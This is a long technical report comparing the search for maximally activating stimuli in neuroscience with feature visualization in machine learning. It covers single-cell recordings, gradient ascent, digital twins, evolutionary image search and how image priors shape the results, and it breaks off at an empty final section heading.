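# Maximally activating stimuli in neuroscience and feature visualization in machine learning

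## Preferred stimuli in brains and networks: the background

A maximally activating stimulus is the input that makes one element of a nervous system or artificial neural network respond most strongly. Neuroscientists have searched for such inputs since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in the visual system, by showing an animal one pattern after another while recording from a single nerve cell. Machine-learning researchers began the same search in trained networks around 2009, usually by having a computer generate the image. Researchers in both fields tend to name the element after the stimulus they find, such as an "edge detector" or a "face cell", which is convenient but implies more than the search establishes.

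The two fields use different terms for most of these concepts, so this report uses a shared vocabulary. A *unit* is a biological neuron or recording site, or a neuron, channel or learned feature in an artificial network. Its *activation* is the size of its response. A *natural exemplar* is an image chosen from a dataset because it activates a unit strongly. An *optimised image* is one that an algorithm synthesises to activate a unit strongly. Neuroscientists call it a most exciting input, and machine-learning researchers call it a feature visualization.

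### Recording a neuron and mapping its field

Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes. The spikes of one cell are much alike, so physiologists usually take the firing rate, in spikes per second, as its activation. To count spikes, they push a thin electrode into the tissue until its tip is beside one cell, and amplify the voltage changes there. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, used sharpened tungsten wires in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, with a muscle relaxant to keep the eyes still. They recorded several hundred units but based their findings on forty-five, which they studied for two to nine hours each.

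The *receptive field* of a visual neuron is the area of the retina (or the matching part of the scene) where light can change the cell's firing. Hubel and Wiesel mapped it with a small spot of light. They marked an area excitatory if the spot raised the firing rate, and inhibitory if the spot lowered the rate or set off a burst only when the light went out. Many maps showed a long, narrow strip of one type with the opposite type on either side.

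One of these cells responded weakly to a spot one degree wide in the middle of its field and not at all to a spot that covered the whole field. A vertical slit of light, one degree by eight, made it respond strongly. A horizontal slit had no effect, but as the experimenters turned the slit towards the vertical, the cell began to respond, and its responses rose quickly to a maximum. The vertical slit was effective because it lay along the excitatory strip on the cell's map, where the effects of light add up, while a horizontal slit covered a little of that strip and a larger part of the inhibitory flanks.

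Turning the slit traced out part of the cell's *tuning function*, the rule that gives a unit's activation for every stimulus. This can be written as f(x), where x is the stimulus and f(x) is the activation averaged over repeats, because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies. Images can vary in too many ways to measure all of f, so physiologists measure slices of it. For example, they vary the angle of a bar, hold everything else constant, and plot the firing rate. The preferred or optimal stimulus is the single point x at which f is highest. *Selectivity* is how much more strongly the unit responds to some stimuli than to others.

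Hubel and Wiesel later named cells like the one above simple cells. Mollon (1977) explains in *Neural Analysis* that a map made with flashing spots predicts a simple cell's response to a stationary bar or edge. The map can therefore be used to work out both the cell's best stimulus and its responses to most others. Much of the later difficulty comes from cells for which nobody has such a map.

### From fly detectors to hand cells

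Horace Barlow had already linked a cell's best stimulus to a purpose in 1953. Recording from ganglion cells in the frog's retina (the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve), he found a class that responded especially to a small object moving within the receptive field, and noted that they could serve the frog as "fly detectors". Mollon notes that physiologists later found cells with these properties in the retinas of many vertebrates, including primates. The fly-detector explanation did not fit these cells, although their best stimulus was much the same.

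Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, turned the search into an explicit two-step method. They looked first for the stimulus that caused the largest activity in one optic nerve fibre, and then for the aspect of it that mattered, so that changing anything else made little difference. They thought spots of light were a poor probe for an animal that lives by catching prey, so they placed the frog facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere and moved small objects across it with a magnet held behind.

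They sorted the fibres into four main types. They found the "net convexity detectors" most remarkable. These fibres responded to a small dark object moving through the field but not to a long straight edge. In one demonstration, they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, and the fibre stayed silent. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the fibre responded very well. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the fibre stopped responding. These controls are more informative than the best stimulus alone because they show that neither movement nor the presence of a small dark shape is enough to explain the response.

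In a closing passage reproduced in Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, Lettvin's group treated a fibre's output as a measure of how much a stimulus contained of the quality that excites the fibre maximally. They admitted they had been tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers". Barlow, Hill and Levick, who studied the rabbit's retina, agreed with much of the analysis in 1964 but wrote that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

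The search became harder further along the visual pathway because researchers didn't know which stimuli to try. In 1972 Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, reported on 263 neurons in and around the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing on the underside of the monkey's temporal lobe. One neuron had responded to none of their light stimuli, but it fired vigorously when someone waved a hand in front of the screen. The group spent the next twelve hours testing paper cutouts on that cell. No simple physical measure matched the ranking of the cutouts by response, but the ranking did match how closely each one resembled the shadow of a monkey's hand, as judged by the experimenters. Hand shapes with the fingers pointing down produced very little response.

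The hand cell became famous, but Gross and colleagues found only three units that responded best to hand-like shapes. They said that most units had their own preferred stimuli, and described their usual stimuli as impoverished compared with what they could have shown. A few other cells responded better to photographs of faces or trees than to the standard bars, but the experimenters never worked out which features of those pictures were responsible.

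Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) surveyed such cells more systematically in *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*. They used edges and bars as well as models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces, and tried to isolate the critical features whenever a cell responded. Keiji Tanaka's laboratory in Japan developed this into a routine, described in *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996). The experimenters first tested a cell with many three-dimensional models of animals and plants, shown from different sides. They filmed the most effective models and used a computer to find which image drove the cell hardest. They then simplified that image step by step while they watched the firing rate. The simplest combination of features that still produced the maximal response was the cell's "critical feature".

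For one cell, this process reduced a water bottle to an upright ellipse with a projection pointing down. Another cell responded best to a model pear. Its critical feature was a rounded knob sticking out at ten o'clock from a rounded body, with a smooth concave neck between them. Neither the knob nor the body alone produced a response. A square knob abolished the response, half a body cut it by 51%, and a straight or sharp-cornered neck cut it by 78 or 85%. The width and length of the knob hardly mattered. Nobody could have predicted these results from the label "pear cell". After studying hundreds of cells, Tanaka concluded that most in this region need features of moderate complexity, more complex than a coloured bar but less complex than a whole object.

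The reduction method starts from the most effective object in the laboratory's collection and only simplifies that object, so it can miss a more effective feature that no object in the collection contained.

### One cell or many

Barlow wrote in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that he had at first believed little of what Lettvin's group reported. Three years later he based a general theory on cells of that kind in *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?*, which sets out five propositions he called dogmas. The first, according to The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is that the right level of explanation is interactions between cells, rather than anything larger or smaller. The second is that sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that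 experience and development fit each cell's "trigger feature" to patterns that recur in the input. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word denotes. The fifth is that a high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

If Barlow's neuron doctrine is right, a cell's best stimulus nearly defines the cell. The pattern that produces the highest firing rate is the one whose presence the cell indicates with most certainty. Weaker responses need no separate explanation, because they only indicate the same pattern with less certainty. Barlow wrote that a percept involves a small selection of cells rather than just one, but each cell would still have a meaning that experimenters could identify by studying cells one at a time.

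The rival view is population coding, in which information lies in the pattern of activity across many cells with overlapping tuning functions. A single cell's firing rate is ambiguous. For example, a cell tuned to vertical bars may fire at half its maximum because the bar leans left, leans right, or is faint. Cells with different tuning peaks resolve the ambiguity, and a cell's moderate responses are then as informative as its strongest ones.

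Some of the evidence for this view comes from human perception. If a person stares for a minute at a grating of fine stripes and then looks at a somewhat coarser one, the second grating looks coarser than it is. Mollon's explanation is that neurons tuned to different stripe widths have overlapping responses, and the perceived width depends on where activity peaks across all of them. Staring weakens the responses of neurons that respond to the first grating, especially those tuned to it, so the peak for any neighbouring width moves further away. The account also predicts no shift when the two gratings are identical, and the largest shift when their stripe widths differ by some amount, which measurements put at half an octave to an octave (an octave is a doubling or halving). This evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded the neurons, but it is hard to explain if each cell simply signals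 its own feature.

Tanaka's recordings are also consistent with a population code. Neighbouring cells in the inferotemporal cortex usually responded to similar features but differed in detail, so one object would activate many of them to different degrees. The two views differ in degree, over how many cells jointly represent an object and how much of each cell's tuning function matters. A catalogue of best stimuli explains less about a system the more that system relies on populations.

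### The same search in an artificial network

A convolutional network is an artificial network built for images. It receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, perhaps three by three for each colour. To apply a filter to one patch of the picture, the computer multiplies each number by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and a constant, and typically replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the activation of one unit. Applying the same filter at every position produces a map of activations called a channel. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right produces high activations where the picture changes from dark on the left to light on the right. Its negative and positive weights act much like Hubel and Wiesel's inhibitory and excitatory regions.

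The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of channels. A unit in the second layer of three-by-three filters depends on a five-by-five patch of pixels, and most networks also shrink the maps, so receptive fields grow with depth. The last layer turns the final activations into scores, such as one for each category of object. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the network's errors. Nobody decides what a unit in a middle layer should respond to, so researchers have to find out after training, as physiologists do with neurons.

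Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the physiologist's question as an optimisation problem. Holding the trained network fixed, they looked for

x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

that is, the image x with the highest activation f(x) among all images of a given overall magnitude ρ. Without the limit, a computer could often raise the activation for ever by turning up the contrast. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits this work with introducing the problem under the name "activation maximization".

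Erhan and colleagues considered studying a unit through the natural images that activated it most, but saw several difficulties. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and how to combine them, and it is hard to tell by inspection what the images have in common or which part of each one activated the unit. So they started from random pixels and repeatedly adjusted the image in the direction that raised the unit's activation.

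The best image for a first-layer unit can be calculated exactly. Before any cut-off at zero, the unit computes a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. Its best image of magnitude ρ is therefore x* = ρw/‖w‖, a rescaled copy of the filter. Substituting back gives f(x) = (‖w‖/ρ)(x*·x) + b, so the best image and the constants ‖w‖/ρ and b determine the response to every other image. The same is true of an idealized simple cell. Deeper units apply several nonlinear steps in sequence, and no such formula exists for them.

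The results for deeper units were better than the group expected. They used deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, two older kinds of non-convolutional network, trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. Most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. This agreement broke down on 20×20-pixel patches, and they warned that larger images might not yield a simple picture of a high-layer unit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) nonetheless applied the approach to convolutional networks trained to classify photographs.

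Gross used paper cutouts and Erhan used gradients, but both were looking for the highest point of a tuning function. A neuron's responses are noisy, and the electrode may lose the cell before the experimenter has finished testing. A network responds to the same image identically every time, and a computer can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the response. But in both cases the result depends on which stimuli the search could reach, whether a set of cardboard shapes or every image of magnitude ρ.

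### Four claims that a best stimulus can seem to support

For the cell that fired at a waved hand, "a hand drives this cell most" is a claim about the peak of its tuning function. Gross and colleagues' twelve hours of tests with cutouts support that claim, at least for the shapes they had available.

"This cell responds to hands" is a stronger claim than one about the cell's peak response, because it describes the tuning function as a whole. Testing it requires stimuli away from the peak, including hands in odd positions and things that are not hands, like the variations Tanaka made on the pear. A nonlinear unit may also have a second peak elsewhere, and some units respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

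Hands reliably make the cell fire at a high rate, but this does not mean that a high firing rate reliably indicates a hand. Whether the cell *represents* hands depends on how often other things in the monkey's surroundings have the same effect, and on what the rest of the brain does with the signal. Even cells of the same type can encode different things. *Multiplexed computations in retinal ganglion cells of a single type* (Deny, Ferrari et al., 2017) found that rat ganglion cells of one type encoded a moving object's position if they were close to it, while those further away were largely insensitive to position and responded to changes in the object's speed.

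The last claim is that the cell does something for the animal, such as helping it to recognise hands. Recording cannot establish this, however good the stimulus. Researchers test it by *ablation*, removing or silencing a unit to see what changes. Gross and colleagues could cite lesion studies in which monkeys whose inferotemporal cortex had been removed on both sides learned visual discriminations badly, though their acuity remained intact. Those operations removed the whole region, so they don't show what the animal would have lost with that one cell.

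## How a maximally activating image is synthesised

Researchers who synthesise an image for a unit are solving the same problem whether the unit is a neuron or part of a network. They look for

x* = arg max [f(x) − λR(x)], subject to ‖x‖ ≤ ρ.

As before, f(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and ρ caps the image's overall magnitude. R(x) is a penalty that is large for images the researchers want to avoid, such as speckled noise, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The cap and the penalty are both part of the *image prior*, which is anything that limits or biases the images a search can produce.

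As in Erhan and colleagues' version of the problem, the cap prevents the search from raising the activation indefinitely just by increasing contrast. If pixels are measured as differences from mid-grey, ‖x‖ is proportional to the image's contrast. In experiments with living animals, the screen also limits contrast, but a neuron may still respond more strongly to one image than another only because its contrast is higher, so a fair comparison holds contrast constant.

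### Two units whose best inputs can be worked out by hand

A linear unit with two inputs and weights (3, 4) computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. If the input is constrained to norm 1, f(x) = 5 cos θ, where 5 is the length of the weight vector and θ is the angle between the input and the weights. The maximum is at θ = 0, which gives x* = (0.6, 0.8) and a response of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Using only the input with the larger weight, (0, 1), gives a response of 4. Without the constraint, the response has no maximum: (6, 8) gives 50 and (60, 80) gives 500. A penalty on the squared norm can replace the constraint. The penalised objective 3x₁ + 4x₂ − λ(x₁² + x₂²) is highest at (3, 4)/(2λ), which is also (0.6, 0.8) when λ = 2.5.

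The best input also depends on the kind of limit imposed. If each input can independently take any value between −1 and 1, the best input is (1, 1), with a response of 7, and the inputs are no longer in a 3:4 ratio. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, saw this effect when they computed the ideal images for first-layer units of a network. Pixel values had to lie between 0 and 1, so each value in the ideal image was either 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its weight. The images therefore contained only black, white and six saturated colours, and the group had to fade the pixels with small weights to show which ones mattered.

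The second unit is a complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel gave this name to cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bar of the right orientation at many positions in the receptive field. The usual mathematical description, the energy model, adds two squared filter outputs:

f(x) = (a·x)² + (b·x)².

The filters a and b are small striped patches with the same orientation and stripe width, but the stripes of b are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. As vectors, they have norm 1 and are at right angles. Any input of the form x = a cos φ + b sin φ also has norm 1, and its response is cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the highest possible. The best inputs therefore form a circle, and moving around it slides the stripes across the patch.

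Optimisation finds one point on that circle, determined by the starting image. The gradient of f is 2(a·x)a + 2(b·x)b, so a search that follows it strengthens a and b in the proportions they already had in the initial noise. The search might well end at a, which is also the best image for a simple cell with the single filter a, for which f(x) = a·x. The two optimised images would then be identical, but swapping light and dark, which turns a into −a, would still maximise the complex cell's response while minimising the simple cell's.

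### Gradient ascent through a network's own weights

Researchers know every weight of an artificial network, so they can calculate how the activation would change if any pixel became slightly brighter. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe the basic procedure. They freeze the trained weights, pick a unit and start from a random image. The computer runs the image through the network to get f(x). It then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to get the gradient ∂f/∂x, which has one number for every pixel value. It updates the image by

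x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where η is a small step size, and repeats the process. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps for each image. Training a network involves the same backward calculation, except that training changes the weights instead of the image.

For the linear unit above, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step with η = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4). Scaling that back to norm 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29) and an activation of 4.04. The next step gives 4.56, and further steps approach 5. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, and the search can only go uphill from where it starts, so it can end at a local maximum, an image with a higher activation than its immediate neighbours but perhaps not the highest overall.

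Researchers must also choose what f measures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list several options, including a neuron at one position, a whole channel, and the network's score for a category such as "bee". They used channels for most of their images. For a category, f can be either the raw score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores together. A search can raise the probability of "bee" by removing evidence for every other category, without adding anything that looks like a bee. In their experience, optimising the raw score produced better-looking images, although they note that the reason may be that probabilities are harder to optimise.

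Optimizing pixels directly with no penalty usually produces noise that activates the unit strongly but is meaningless to a person. Much of the practical work therefore goes into designing the image prior.

### Gradient ascent through a digital twin

Researchers can't apply the chain rule to a living brain, so some build a *digital twin*, a network fitted to recorded responses that predicts how particular neurons will respond to new stimuli. They then optimise an image on the twin and show it to the animal.

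Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this in the primary visual cortex (V1) of five awake mice. On the first day they showed each mouse 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each while recording more than 2,000 neurons under a microscope, using a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict the responses, with three layers shared by all the neurons and separate output weights for each neuron. The model also took into account running, pupil size and eye position, which affect a mouse's visual responses. Its predictions for new photographs reached about 78% of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed.

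They then ran gradient ascent on the model, averaging the gradient over four separately trained copies to reduce noise. On later days they found the same cells again and showed each optimised image 20 times, along with comparison images of the same average brightness and contrast.

The group mainly compared the optimised image with each neuron's linear receptive field, which they obtained by removing the nonlinear steps from the model and optimising again. Of 750 neurons, 569 responded more to the optimised image. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of them, while ten neurons responded significantly more to the linear receptive field. In one mouse the group also tested Gabor patches, which are striped patches that fade towards the edges and are the textbook stimulus for V1. Of 150 neurons, 131 responded more to the optimised image than to the best Gabor patch. Since the energy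 model's best image is always a Gabor patch, this is also evidence against that model for these cells. The optimised image also produced a stronger response than the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped and matched for contrast, in 114 of 150 neurons.

Walker and colleagues considered only neurons that both models predicted reasonably well, and from these chose the 150 in each mouse for which the nonlinear model had the largest advantage over the linear one. This selection made a difference more likely, so the figure of 569 out of 750 is good evidence that such neurons exist but a poor estimate of how common they are in mouse V1.

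The optimised images made the mouse neurons fire more than the linear fields did, but when the group used both as linear filters, the linear fields better predicted the responses to ordinary photographs. This differs from the unit with weights (3, 4), whose best input is also the filter that predicts every other response. The optimised images relied on nonlinear steps that no single filter can describe.

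Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo published a similar experiment in 2019 on macaque V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they began with a network trained to recognise objects in more than a million labelled photographs. They showed the same images to the network and to the monkeys, and used the responses to match V4 neurons to units in the network, five to forty neurons at a time. The images they synthesised from this model produced about 40% more activity on average than natural images. According to a news report on Wiserpub, the synthetic images produced more firing at 40 of 59 recording sites than any picture of a real object. The researchers also tried the harder task of activating one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and succeeded with most of the neurons they tested.

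MIT News also reports that the model predicted V4 responses with nearly 90% accuracy for natural images, but about 54% for synthetic ones. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because the synthetic images were unlike anything in the model's training data. Optimisation adds to the problem, because a search for the highest prediction favours images whose responses the model overestimates, as well as images that produce strong responses. The predicted maximum will therefore tend to be too high, and only a recording from the animal can show by how much.

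### Evolution guided by firing rates

The third route needs no model of the neuron. Experimenters show a batch of images and score each one by the firing rate it evokes, and a search algorithm uses the scores to generate the next batch. Ponce and colleagues used this method in the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques.

The algorithm changed a list of 4,096 numbers, called an image code, rather than changing pixels directly. A generative network trained on more than a million photographs turned each code into a colour picture. Each experiment began with 40 codes for random grey textures. The monkey looked at a spot on the screen while the images appeared for a tenth of a second each, with short blanks in between. Each code's score was the number of spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds after its image appeared, minus the background rate. The ten codes with the highest scores passed unchanged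 into the next generation. The algorithm made another 30 by combining pairs of codes, choosing higher-scoring codes more often as parents. Each new code took about three-quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other, and each number had a one in four chance of a random change. This continued for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

Firing to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The group had also mixed natural reference images into every generation for comparison. The highest response to a synthetic image was significantly greater than the highest response to a reference image in 24 experiments and significantly lower in one. In the other 21, the two did not differ significantly. Natural images evoked the stronger response at a few sites. At one of them, the best natural images showed a member of the animal-care staff in a mask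 and gown, and evoked a response about 4% stronger than the evolved images did.

For one neuron, separate runs on three different days each produced a brown object on a plain background, topped by a rounded pink or brown area with small dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the same neuron responded best to the faces and torsos of monkeys. The three synthetic images were similar but not identical. One would expect this if the neuron, like the complex cell, has many equally good inputs, but noise and chance in the search could also explain the differences.

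Xiao and Kreiman tested the method on artificial networks in *XDream* (2020), where they could compare the result with a very large set of photographs. They gave the algorithm only the activations, as in an animal experiment, and let it present 10,000 images. For a unit trained to detect goldfish, the best of 10,000 random photographs produced an activation of 31, the best of more than 1.4 million produced 41, and the evolved image produced 72. The method also beat the best photograph for most units in the other networks they tried, though not reliably for early layers in two of them.

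Images optimised from different starting codes differed in detail, but their activations were usually within about 10% of each other. In late layers, an image halfway between two of these images activated the unit less than either did. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that the unit may have separate sets of strong stimuli, or a single curved set. The complex cell illustrates the second possibility. The midpoint (a + b)/2 lies inside the circle and gives a response of only 0.5, even though an unbroken path of perfect stimuli connects a and b. A lower activation halfway between two optimised images is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to two different things.

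Later experiments replaced the genetic algorithm with CMA-ES, which draws each batch of codes from a normal distribution, then moves the distribution towards the codes that scored well and stretches it in the directions that helped. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, ran more than 250 such experiments in two macaques. The final images evoked stronger responses than the first generation in 91 to 97% of experiments at the border of V1 and V2, but in inferotemporal cortex they did so in 71% for one animal and 83% for the other. They also evoked stronger responses than reference images already chosen to suit the site in 89 to 97% of experiments at the V1/V2 border and 55 to 61% in inferotemporal cortex. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used the 2019 generator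 and also found that success was less common in inferotemporal cortex. Firing rose significantly in all 10 experiments in V1, 37 of 38 in V4 and 67 of 106 in posterior inferotemporal cortex. A run may fail because the generator can't produce the neuron's preferred image or because the session ended before the search reached it, so a failure doesn't show that the neuron has no preferred image.

### What differs between a network and a brain

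The most obvious difference is access to the weights, which even a complete map of a brain's wiring would not provide. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits from measured connections between 64 types of cell. The wiring map gave the number of synapses between cells, but not the strength of a synapse or how quickly each type of cell responds. They had to find 734 such values by training the model to detect motion, and the values varied across 50 trained models with identical wiring. The best of these models predicted many published recordings well, but a gradient calculated through one of them would still be the model's gradient rather than the fly's.

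The gradient also makes the search in a network efficient, because one backward pass gives the effect of every pixel at once. To measure the same thing in an animal by changing one number at a time, Ponce and colleagues would have needed 4,096 presentations for a single step, even using image codes instead of pixels. At about four images a second, that is 17 minutes. A monkey works for an hour or a few hours before it loses interest, so an evolutionary search has to rely on a cruder signal about which images did better.

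That signal is noisy as well, because a neuron's spike count varies between presentations of the same image. Suppose one image evokes 10 spikes on average and another evokes 12, and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a common approximation for cortical neurons. If each image appears once, the better one will get the lower score about three times in ten. An evolutionary search can tolerate these errors because a good feature survives in many codes and is tested repeatedly. But responses also drift during a session. In the experiments of Rose and colleagues, firing to the unchanging reference images fell slightly as the neurons adapted, so a search has to improve its images just to keep the firing rate steady. Interleaving reference images lets experimenters distinguish this drift from a failure of the search.

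Once a digital twin exists, researchers can run as many searches as they like without recording from the animal again. They can also use it to study other questions. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), for example, used the loop that Walker's group developed to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact. The drawback is model error, which evolution avoids because it scores every image by the real neuron's response. Ponce and colleagues report that their evolved images could drive neurons harder than images optimised on network models of the same kind of neuron. That comparison was made in 2019, and better models would narrow the gap.

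Checking the result in a network is easy because the computer can feed the finished image back in and read off the exact activation. With a twin, the experimenters must find the same neuron again on another day, and Walker and colleagues made three-dimensional scans of the tissue for this purpose. The neurons' responses to the optimised images correlated with the model's predictions at 0.68 on average. With evolution, every score comes from the real neuron, but the highest score in a noisy session partly reflects luck. Experimenters can address this by showing the winning images again, as Ponce's group did with the neuron that preferred monkeys. Two days after the original run, they presented its evolved images together with the 2,550 natural ones, 10 to 12 times each. Images from late generations still produced the strongest responses.

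## How the image prior shapes the result

Part of any optimised image comes from the image prior. Showing a neuron its evolved image again confirms that the neuron responds to it, but doesn't show how much of the image the neuron's activity determined. The prior's effect is easiest to see in artificial networks, where researchers can run the same search with a strong prior, a weak one or none.

### Why a search without a prior produces noise

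The speckle from unconstrained gradient ascent on pixels has a lot of energy at high spatial frequencies, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* links this speckle to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that a search without safeguards still often produces these artefacts.

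Part of the cause is how the gradient travels back through the network. A max-pooling layer shrinks a map of activations by keeping only the largest value in each small block, say two by two. On the way back, that position receives the whole gradient and the other three receive none, so neighbouring pixels get very different updates. With average pooling, each position would get a quarter. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compared the two and found more high-frequency power in the gradients of networks with max-pooling. Filters that move more than one pixel at a time have a similar effect. A filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once.

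Pooling can't fully explain the excess of high-frequency patterns. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found far more high-frequency energy in images optimised on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, than in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They didn't see this excess in images optimised on older convolutional networks such as VGG.

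Differentiation itself contributes to the speckle by amplifying the components of a response that vary fastest. If a component varies as sin(ωx), its slope is ω cos(ωx), so its maximum steepness grows with ω. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves a general version of this result, and also proves that perturbing the input damps the same components. "Frequency" here means how quickly the response changes as the image changes, not how fine the pattern in the image is, so the theorems explain why gradients are erratic but only indirectly why the images are speckled.

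### Penalties and random shifts

The remedies of about 2015 acted on the speckle directly. One penalized differences between neighbouring pixels. If the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, a row of eight pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) has a penalty of 7 when black and white alternate, 1 when there is a single sharp edge, and 7 × (1/7)² = 1/7 when the row is an even ramp from black to white. The penalty therefore suppresses speckle, but it also favours blurry ramps over edges, even though many units respond to edges. Blurring the image at every step has much the same drawback. Some researchers instead used a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges.

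*Feature Visualization* represented the image as a sum of waves and rescaled them so that the search could change coarse patterns more easily than fine ones. The rescaling doesn't move the maxima of the activation, but it can change which one the search reaches.

With random transformations, the computer shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at each step before it calculates the gradient, so the search maximises the average of f(τ(x)) over many transformations τ. Suppose a linear unit responds to stripes that alternate black and white from pixel to pixel. A shift of one pixel swaps black and white and reverses the sign of the response, so the average over shifted and unshifted copies is zero. For a unit matched to stripes that repeat every 32 pixels, the same shift preserves 98% of the response. The search therefore keeps the coarse stripes but drops the fine ones, along with any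 other fine pattern whose effect depends on exact position, even if the unit normally responds to it.

These tools are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) visualises the features of a sparse autoencoder using a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set.

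### MACO's fixed spectrum

Fel and colleagues found that the older recipe failed on large modern networks however many transformations they added. Their alternative, MACO, constrains the image's frequencies instead of penalising them. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs, r, and lets the search change only the phases φ:

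x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The group chose phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase. The magnitudes also determine an image's norm, by Parseval's theorem, so this constraint does the work of the cap ρ as well.

Other networks assigned MACO's images to the intended category more often than images made with the older Fourier method. For images optimised on a ResNet, a convolutional network, a DenseNet chose the intended category for 93% of MACO's images and 25% of the Fourier images. For images optimised on a vision transformer, the figures were 66% and 31%.

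MACO still needs random crops and added noise. Removing both raised the activation of the category units in one transformer from about 5 to 11.7, but made the images less like photographs. Their Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics, rose from 208 to 325.

MACO's fixed spectrum also rules out some images. A plain grating, for example, has all its energy at one frequency, so MACO can't produce one, even for a unit that responds most strongly to gratings. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum, for example to reveal a spurious cue that a network has learned.

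### Searching among a generator's images

A generative network, like the one in the 2019 evolution experiments, is a stronger prior. The search maximises f(G(z)), where G(z) is the image that the generator produces from code z, so it can reach only images that G can produce. These tend to be the most realistic optimised images, but nobody can tell by looking at them which parts reflect the unit and which reflect the generator. Fel's group avoided generators for this reason.

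*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search further, to text prompts. It adjusts the words of a prompt until a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise in steps, produces images that activate the target. This search will work poorly for a unit that responds to a curve or texture with no common name.

Here too, more realistic images can produce less activation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, used a diffusion model to synthesise images for regions of the human visual cortex and compared their method with an earlier one, BrainACTIV. Their images were closer to photographs for all seven regions tested. The predicted increase in activity was larger than BrainACTIV's for three regions, smaller for three and equal for one. For the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, their images' distance from photographs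 was 154, compared with 256 for BrainACTIV, but the predicted increase was also lower, at 0.89 compared with 0.98. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, ran gradient ascent on a different model of the brain. Their images for the same area produced about four times the predicted activity of a face photograph, and they describe them as adversarial super-stimuli, not typical examples. Both results are model predictions, and neither group reports scanning people as they viewed the new images.

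A strong prior produces images that people can recognise, but the recognisable part may come from the prior rather than the unit. Weakening the prior lets the unit's own function determine more of the image, though people may then not recognise anything in it.

### Matching natural images in 2025 and 2026

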